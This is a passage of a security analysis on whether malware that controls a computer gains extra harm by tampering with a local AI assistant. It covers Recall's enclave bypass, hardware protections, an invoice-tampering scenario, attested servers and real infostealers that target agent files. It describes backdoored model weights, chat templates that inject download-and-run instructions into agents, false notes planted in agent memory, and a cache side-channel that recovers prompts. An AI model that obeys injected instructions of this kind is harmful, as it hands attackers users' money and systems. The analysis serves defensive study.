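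Recall now encrypts its pictures. Thurrott's *Microsoft Details How it Made Windows 11’s Recall Feature More Secure* quotes Microsoft's David Weston as saying that the TPM protects the encryption keys and that only code in an enclave can use them. The keys are also tied to Windows Hello, which checks the user's face, fingerprint or PIN.

In 2026, the security researcher Alexander Hagenah published a test tool that extracted pictures from Windows Recall without breaking the encryption or entering the enclave. To show users their history, the enclave has to pass decrypted pictures to an ordinary program that displays them. According to iTnews' *Microsoft says new Windows Recall bypass isn't a vulnerability*, Hagenah's tool injected code into that program without administrator privileges, then requested the pictures in the normal way.

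The protection still had some effect. TechSpot notes that the tool had to wait until the user signed in to Recall. But Neowin's *Windows 11's controversial Recall is under fire again, while Microsoft denies flaws* reports that the tool could get the most recent picture without a sign-in. A summary on daily.dev says that another researcher, Kevin Beaumont, confirmed the main finding.

Hagenah reported this to Microsoft in March. The company closed the case on 3 April and told him, according to CSO, that the behaviour "does not represent a bypass of a security boundary". This fits its general position, because Windows doesn't promise to separate two ordinary programs running under the same account. But users who heard that an enclave protected their history could reasonably have expected it to stop malware without special privileges. Hagenah suggests that Microsoft protect the display program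 against outside code, which seems sensible, though malware in the kernel could still read the pictures as they reached the screen.

The test demonstrated only theft, but the weakness also matters for tampering because code inside the display program could change what it displays. An AI assistant running in an enclave would have the same problem, because its answers must leave the enclave before the user can read them.

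### Processor, graphics card and neural chip

Most people's local models don't run in an enclave, and ordinary computers in 2026 offer no easy way to run them in one. Windows enclaves run on the main processor, in an environment that Microsoft describes as quite limited, with C as the only officially supported language. Intel used to build a different kind of enclave into its consumer processors but began dropping it from new ones in 2021.

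Speed is another obstacle. A typical model has to read nearly all its weights to produce one token, so a processor that reads main memory at 80 gigabytes per second can produce at most 20 tokens per second with a four-gigabyte model. A graphics card that reads its own memory at 800 gigabytes per second could produce up to 200. Moving the model from the card to an enclave on the processor would make it about ten times slower, not counting any overhead from the enclave itself.

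The enclave can't simply pass the work to the graphics card, because malware in the kernel can reach the card's memory through its driver. Neural chips have the same problem, because ordinary programs also reach them through drivers. Recall's enclave protects stored pictures and the operations on them, but it doesn't protect models that the user installs and runs on the neural chip.

Macs protect some parts of the system better. Their Secure Enclave is a small, separate processor that protects keys and fingerprint data, and macOS prevents even the root user from changing Apple's system files in normal use. But the Secure Enclave doesn't run language models, and macOS doesn't give system-file protection to a model or agent the user downloads.

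Server hardware can provide more protection. NVIDIA's H100, a graphics card for data centres, has a *confidential computing* mode, which protects data from the computer's own operator while the hardware processes it. The card blocks outside access to its memory and exchanges encrypted data with a protected virtual machine on the main processor. It can also produce its own attestation, so software can check the card before sending it any weights.

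Much of the slowdown in this mode comes from encrypting the traffic between processor and card, so it depends on how much data has to cross. Suppose, using invented speeds, that encryption slows that connection from 25 to 5 gigabytes per second. Loading the four-gigabyte model would then take 0.8 seconds instead of 0.16, but this happens only once. A request of 10,000 tokens then needs only about 40 kilobytes, and the user wouldn't notice the delay. If the card had room for only half the model and the program sent the other half across for every token, the transfer alone would take 0.4 seconds per token instead of 0.08. Protected inference (running a model in protected memory) can therefore add little delay on a card with enough memory for the whole model but be painfully slow on a card without it.

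### The invoice with a perfectly protected model

Suppose the user's computer runs its model in a flawless enclave on fast protected hardware, and nobody can alter the weights, but malware controls the rest of the computer, including the kernel.

A user asks the assistant to pay a supplier's invoice for 1,840 euros. Her request passes from the keyboard through the kernel to the host program, and malware can add an instruction on the way. The invoice is read from disk through the same kernel. If malware changes 4471 to 9026 in the invoice before the text enters the enclave where the model runs, the model correctly copies 9026 into its tool call. An attestation from the enclave would still confirm that the right model produced this answer.

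If the malware does not change the invoice, the model writes 4471 in its tool call. The malware changes the number after the call leaves the enclave but before it reaches the payment form. The malware also controls the screen, so it shows the user 4471, and the user approves the payment.

Putting more of the work inside the enclave would help. The supplier could sign its invoices, and the enclave could check the signature with a public key it stored before the infection, so altered text would fail the check. The enclave could also send the payment to the bank over its own encrypted connection, so that nothing on the computer could change the account number on the way. Microsoft gives an example in a database product, where an enclave creates its own keys and passes sensitive data only to a client it has verified.

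Such a system would need the cooperation of the supplier, the bank and the maker of the assistant. It would still leave the user's request unprotected, because the enclave has no keyboard or screen of its own. Malware could send the enclave a request to pay a different invoice with a genuine signature, perhaps one from a company the attacker owns. The user would therefore have to confirm the payment on a separate device, as with online banking.

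### Which protections cover which tampering

The table assumes that malware gained control of the kernel after the computer started. It omits driver rules and Administrator Protection because they have already failed by that point.

| Protection | Inputs | Settings | Weights | Outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Signature check on the same computer | No | No | No, since malware can falsify the check | No |
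| Attestation of the startup | No | No | No, since the record is older than the infection | No |
| Windows policy on tool servers | No | No, since malware can change the policy | No | No |
| Model in an enclave | No | Only those stored inside it | Yes | Only until they leave the enclave |
| Model on a server | No | Only the server's own | Yes | Only until they reach the computer |
| Whole task on a clean device, with the original documents | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

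The row on tool servers refers to a new control in Windows 11 26H2. TecnoAndroid's *Windows 11 26H2* describes a policy that lets administrators specify which AI programs may connect to which tool servers. Without such a policy, a program needs only the user's consent, which lasts 30 days by default.

This policy could have helped against SANDWORM_MODE, which added its own tool server with the user's privileges. That depends on whether the assistant connects through Windows, since a program that starts its tool servers directly may bypass the policy. The policy offers no protection once malware has administrator privileges and can rewrite it.

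Several of the other entries also improve if the malware has only the user's privileges. Such malware can't give false file contents to a checker in the kernel or change a model file in a folder that only administrators can write to. The entries for inputs and settings improve much less, because the AI program keeps most of these in the user's own account. They are also the parts of an assistant that real worms have altered.

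### Moving the model to an attested server

With an ordinary AI service, the user has to take the provider's word for which software handles her request. An attested server provides evidence by starting from measured software and having its protected hardware sign a report of the measurements along with a public key. The user's program checks the report, then encrypts the request with that key so that only a server running the approved software can read it.

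Apple introduced a system of this kind, Private Cloud Compute, in 2024 for requests too demanding for its devices. Apple publishes the server software for outside researchers to examine and records measurements of it in a public log. A user's device encrypts its request only for servers whose software appears in that log. Apple also designed the servers to keep no user data after answering and to prevent its own staff from accessing them while they run. Users still have to trust Apple's hardware and the program on their own device that checks the server's report.

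This is strong protection against a dishonest employee or an intruder at the provider. It offers little more than an ordinary server does against malware on the user's own computer. Any server already keeps the weights out of the malware's reach, and the attestation provides evidence only about the server, while the attacker in the invoice case is at the user's end of the connection.

Malware on the computer can also interfere with the check. The local program decides whether to accept the server's report, so malware that can change the program can make it accept any report. The malware can also send the request to another server and display a reassuring message. If she sent the same request from a clean phone, the phone could check the report properly, but then she could also read the invoice on the phone.

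The server could require an attestation from the user's computer in return and refuse to serve any computer that started with unapproved software. This would exclude some infected computers, but not one that started clean and was infected later.

A provider can reduce the exposure somewhat by keeping the agent's memory and settings on its servers. Malware could then no longer edit them as files, and the provider could keep a history of changes that the malware couldn't erase. But the user normally changes her settings from her own computer, and malware there can send the same commands through her logged-in session. To prevent this, the provider would have to ask for confirmation on another device before storing a new account number for a supplier, much as a bank does before a payment.

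## Whether tampering with the AI adds harm once the computer is lost

Malware in the kernel doesn't need an assistant to steal from the computer's owner. It can open her bank's website while she is logged in, fill in a payment to 9026 and hide the window. A sceptic could therefore argue that tampering with AI software doesn't deserve separate attention:

1. Malware with kernel control can already do whatever the user can do on the computer.
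2. Tampering with the AI program gives the malware no further power.
3. Therefore tampering with the AI is not a separate threat, and owners should simply try to prevent the infection.

Raymond Chen, a veteran Windows developer, argues in Microsoft's *Reporting on what you could do* that an attack adds no harm if the attacker needs access that already allows the same harm. Someone had reported a program as vulnerable because it would run a malicious file planted in a protected Windows folder. Only an administrator can write to that folder, and an administrator doesn't need the program to do the same damage, so Chen calls using it "just adding style points". In Microsoft's *It rather involved being on the other side of this airtight hatchway* (2026), he compares a similar report to a complaint that a locked door opens from the inside, because it involves an administrator turning off security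 features.

If Chen's reasoning applies to AI programs, a special defence for the assistant would be wasted effort, because the malware could disable that defence. An assistant that writes 9026 would be just one of many programs that malware can misuse.

### What browser makers refuse to promise

Browser makers have turned this reasoning into policy. Chromium's *Chrome Security FAQ* excludes from Chrome's threat model attacks by anyone who can run software with the rights of the user's account. Such an attacker can replace Chrome's program files, change its settings and read everything in the account, so Chromium's developers believe that no defence inside Chrome or any other application could give a serious guarantee. They exclude malware infections for the same reason, even if the attacker is remote and the malware has no special privileges.

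Microsoft takes a similar position on Edge. Its *Browser Security Bugs that Aren't* explains that Windows lets one ordinary program run code inside another, so malware can read Edge's secrets and change its behavior. Edge encrypts saved passwords, but malware can copy them from memory as Edge retrieves them. Microsoft therefore describes the encryption as a deterrent and doesn't promise it will stop a determined attacker.

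Under Chromium's rules for Chrome's AI features, a web page getting the AI to take a harmful action may count as a security flaw, but a misleading answer doesn't. The features treat anything that arrives through the user's own input box as trusted, so if malware on the user's computer adds a sentence to a request, Chromium accepts no responsibility for the result.

These policies are reasonable, but they determine which problems a browser maker will fix. An attack they exclude can still do extra harm. For example, Microsoft doesn't guarantee the safety of passwords saved in Edge on an infected computer, but a thief gets more from a computer with 200 saved passwords than from one with none. The sceptic needs a separate argument that AI programs are different from saved passwords.

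### What the malware cannot do without the user

The sceptic's first premise is too broad, because the user may have secrets that are not on the computer. For example, a hardware security key keeps its secret in a small separate device. Malware can send a login request to a connected key but can't copy the secret, and many keys respond only when someone touches them. Boyton and Sancho report in *From Stealers to Systems* that stolen passwords are losing resale value because of phishing-resistant logins, including passkeys, which replace passwords with keys stored on a device. But these logins don't protect the session that follows, as online banking showed.

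Other actions require a decision that only the user can make. Her bank may require her to confirm a payment on her phone, or she may be a doctor deciding whether a patient needs an operation. Malware can't make these decisions for her, but it can falsify the information she bases them on.

Malware in the kernel can do anything the computer can do without the user's help. A sceptic who says that tampering with the AI adds no harm therefore has to show that tampering wouldn't make it easier for an attacker to get the user's help.

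### Influence, labour, disguise and reach

A tampered assistant may be able to persuade its user to confirm a payment or touch a security key, because she asked for its advice and may have followed it safely for months. The sceptic can reply that malware has long persuaded people without AI, as the German banking trojans did with their false refund requests, and that it can put a lie in any web page or document. But without an assistant, malware has to invent a reason for the user to act, such as a frozen account, whereas a tampered assistant can answer a question she asked herself with a lie that fits her situation exactly. This seems to be the best argument against the sceptic, although none of the experiments described so far compares how often people believe a false answer from their assistant with how often they believe a false web page.

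An agent can also do work for the attacker. It could search ten years of email for an unpaid invoice and write to the supplier in the user's style. A criminal with thousands of victims has no time to do this by hand.

A sceptic would reply that attackers can use their own AI. Markovic (2026), in *AI-powered infostealer picks out the most profitable parts of your stolen data*, reports that Cisco Talos, a security research group, found an infostealer called VOLTA that uses a model to profile victims from stolen data and rank what is worth taking. According to The Indian Express' *What is Volta-Autodoxer, new AI-enhanced malware profiling victims for hackers in seconds?*, VOLTA tries Claude Opus 4.6 first, then Kimi K2 if Claude refuses, and finally Gemini 2.5 Flash. An Anthropic threat report also describes a criminal using AI to analyse stolen data and profile victims.

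It is unclear whether anyone has used VOLTA in an attack. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) examined 405 malware samples connected to AI, some of which only borrowed a well-known AI name. Only 12 had appeared on computers protected by Unit 42's parent company, Palo Alto Networks. But those observations ended in June 2025, and they wouldn't include an attacker who steals files with ordinary malware and gives them to a model on his own computer. The sceptic is mostly right about labour, because AI labour is cheap to buy. Using the victim's agent saves the attacker some money and lets him search her files without first copying them elsewhere.

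Harmful actions can also look like the agent's normal work. CrowdStrike had this problem when it tried to write alerts for SANDWORM_MODE. In April 2026, however, the security company Field Effect detected malicious commands running through a session of the coding tool Cursor. The attacker had apparently tricked the user into having the agent download an infostealer.

The sceptic can answer that malware in the kernel has little need for this disguise against security software on the same computer, because it can interfere with that software directly. But the malware doesn't control an employer's server or a colleague reviewing code, and either may accept an action because it comes from an agent that often does similar things. Even then, the malware can usually send the same request from the user's account, so the disguise matters most when the malware has only her ordinary privileges.

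Finally, an agent may have access to many accounts. SOCRadar, a security company, says that a coding agent's credentials can open every code repository the developer has authorised, whereas a stolen password opens one account. Rubín's *Infostealers Have Found a New Target* reports that the settings for an agent's tool servers may contain keys to databases, cloud services and collaboration tools. A thief can't use every connection, because some require the user's approval or use credentials that expire quickly.

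A browser also keeps its user logged in to many accounts, and VOLTA collects information from victims' Gmail accounts without using their agents. Still, installing an agent can give malware more to reach, because some people connect it to services they rarely open in a browser, or store a database key on the computer only because the agent needs it. But the attacker can steal that key without tampering with the agent, so the added danger comes more from having an agent on an infected computer than from tampering with it.

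### Two infected computers

A user might have two computers with the same files, logged-in accounts and kernel malware. One also has an agent that she has used for six months and connected to her email and accounting software.

The attacker can get the 1,840 euros from either computer, since a false invoice also misleads a user who reads it herself. The invoice case alone therefore doesn't refute the sceptic.

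Here is what the attacker can get only from the computer with the agent, together with the closest substitute on the other computer.

| Available only with the agent | How the attacker gets it | Closest substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Her conversations with the agent, and its memory | Theft | Her email, notes and search history |
| Login tokens and keys stored for the agent | Theft | Her logged-in browser sessions |
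| AI use that she pays for | Theft | An AI account of his own |
| False answers to questions she asks the agent | Tampering | False web pages and documents |
| Harmful actions within work she has delegated | Tampering | The same actions by the malware, which she doesn't expect |
| False notes that mislead the agent after she removes the malware | Tampering | A forwarding rule in her email account |

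Malware that controls a computer has other ways to do nearly everything it could do by tampering with the AI, which supports the claim that tampering gives it little new power. False notes planted in the agent's memory are the hardest exception to dismiss. The claim assumes that the malware is still in control, but if the agent's provider stores its memory, a false note can mislead the user after she reinstalls the operating system, or even on a new computer. An email forwarding rule can also survive a reinstallation, but it only copies her messages to the attacker and doesn't change the advice she gets.

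Tampering with the AI can be a separate threat even if the sceptic is right that it gives malware no further power, because the harm also depends on how often an attack succeeds, how long it lasts and how much it costs. Suppose malware shows a false web page to 100 people and ten act on it, but 30 would act on the same falsehood from their own assistants. The malware has the same control over the computer in both cases, but tampering with the assistants leads three times as many people to act on the falsehood. These numbers are invented, and the true difference could be much smaller or go the other way.

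### A developer, a doctor and a journalist

A developer with a coding agent probably has the most to lose, because her agent can often reach code and services that other people depend on. Malware could put a security flaw in her program without using the agent, but she might notice a change to code she wrote herself. She may be less likely to notice a flaw in the agent's code, because she expects that code to be new to her. If she publishes the program, the flaw reaches people whose computers have no malware. The flaw could also come from an altered model, since Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* reports that ten poisoned training examples made an open-weight model write vulnerable code.

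A doctor's computer might run a local model that looks for tumours in scans. The model has no email account and can't run commands, so an attacker can't use it to do useful work or reach other people or systems. Tampering with it can only influence the doctor's judgement.

How much a false result influences the doctor depends on how she uses the model. If she examines every scan before looking at the model's result, a false result may make her hesitate, but she has her own opinion to compare it with. If the clinic uses the model to decide which scans she sees first, a falsely low score could leave a sick patient waiting for weeks. The malware could instead change the scan, which would mislead both the doctor and the model, and for a single patient this might work just as well. To delay many patients, it would be easier to lower the model's scores than to paint over every tumour convincingly.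 Most criminals would gain little from such tampering, so a more plausible attacker is someone who wants to hurt a particular patient or discredit the clinic.

A journalist may run a model on her own computer so that no AI company receives her source's documents. If that computer is online, theft of the documents is probably a greater danger than tampering, and a thief can copy them without changing anything the model reads or writes.

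*I Know What You Said* (Gao, Hu and colleagues, 2025) demonstrated such a theft with a program that had no special privileges and couldn't read the AI program's memory. A language model keeps a table with one row of numbers for each token. When the model processes a token, the processor copies part of that token's row into its cache, a small store of recently used data. The spying program opened the same model file, so the operating system let both programs share one copy of the table in memory. It then timed its reads of each row. A fast read meant the row was in the cache, so the model had probably just used that token.

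The timing also helped to separate the question from the answer, because a model processes the tokens of a question in a quick burst and then produces its answer one token at a time. The measurements contained many errors, and the tokens of the question came out in the wrong order, so the researchers trained two language models to repair the text.

In tests with llama.cpp, the recovered answers differed from the originals by 5.2% of characters on average, and the recovered questions by 17.3%. Long inputs were much harder to recover exactly. For inputs to Llama-3.1-8B averaging 180 tokens, character-level similarity was only 33%, although a measure of similarity in meaning stayed at 94%. An attacker could learn what a long document was about but might get an account number wrong. The attack requires read access to the model file, and the model's token lookup must run on the main processor,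 as it does by default in common programs.

This is theft without tampering, because the journalist still gets the correct answer. Malware in the kernel wouldn't need the method, since it can read the conversation directly from memory.

Tampering matters more if the journalist's computer never connects to a network. A thief still has to get the stolen text out, perhaps on a USB stick that the journalist later plugs into another computer, but tampering doesn't require getting anything out. Malware could remove a politician's name from the model's summary of 3,000 leaked documents, and she might never open the document that mentions him. Malware could also remove the name from the document itself, but the document would then differ from the source's copy, which would be evidence of tampering. Anyone who noticed the gap in the summary would probably blame the model.

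### What attackers have done

In February 2026, the security company Hudson Rock reported that an infostealer had taken the files of someone's OpenClaw agent. The stolen files included:

- a settings file with the victim's email address and a token for connecting to the agent;
- the private key that identified the victim's device to OpenClaw;
- the description of the agent's persona, and its memory files, which probably contained private messages and records of daily activities.

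The attacker could use the token to connect to the agent from elsewhere if the victim had left the agent reachable from the internet. The attacker could also use the private key to sign messages as the victim's device. Hudson Rock does not report that the attacker did either, or that the malware changed any of the files.

The malware took the agent's files incidentally, because it collected files with certain extensions and folder names and had no component made for OpenClaw. Hudson Rock's technology chief told The Hacker News that it was probably a variant of Vidar, an infostealer that criminals have used since 2018. The OECD's *Infostealer Malware Compromises OpenClaw AI Assistant Data*, an AI-generated entry in the organisation's incident monitor, classes the theft as an AI incident. But by the definitions used here, the attacker stole from an AI program and did not tamper with it.

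Hudson Rock correctly predicted that infostealers would soon have dedicated components for AI agents. In August, Expert Insights' *Kynx Infostealer Ships With Dedicated Module for Stealing Data* (2026) described how Kynx collects data from eight AI and developer tools. Rubín's company, Gen, found more than 5,000 samples of another such infostealer, CallbackBeaver, in 30 days. In October, Infosecurity Magazine's *New Aoki Infostealer Targets AI Coding Assistant Credentials* (2026) reported that Aoki, which had previously ignored AI files, was taking keys and tokens from several coding assistants. The security company Symantec compares these keys to stolen payment cards, because criminals can resell them or run up charges on the victim's account.

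In an earlier article, Hudson Rock warned that malware could also write false facts into an agent's memory, turning the agent into a "persistent insider threat". None of the reports on these infostealers describes this. SANDWORM_MODE and Mini Shai-Hulud did tamper with assistants' settings, but mainly to steal more credentials or keep the malware running.

There is apparently no public report of malware altering a model's weights on a victim's personal computer. Researchers have done it in experiments. In the most recent demonstration, covered by TechRadar's *'Model weights need the same level of scrutiny as code'*, researchers planted a trigger in an eight-billion-weight model by changing ten neurons.

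The nearest real case involves downloaded models. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned nearly 3.3 million public model repositories and found five malicious ones. People had downloaded them 2,428 times by 27 November, and 2,807 times by the time Hugging Face removed them two days later (黃, 2026, *免費本地AI藏致命木馬*). Nobody knows how many computers became infected.

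Two of the models had malware hidden at the end of their files, a part that AI programs ignore. The attacker later altered the chat template, which an AI program uses to format each prompt, so that the model's replies included a command to unpack the malware. The user still had to run that command. According to 黃, the other three models targeted agents. When a conversation contained certain words, their templates added a false instruction to download and run the attacker's code.

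The attackers in this case altered the template in the published files, whereas the sceptic's argument concerns malware that already controls a computer. They did not yet control the computer, so they needed the model to influence its user or agent. With kernel access, they could have started the malware themselves.
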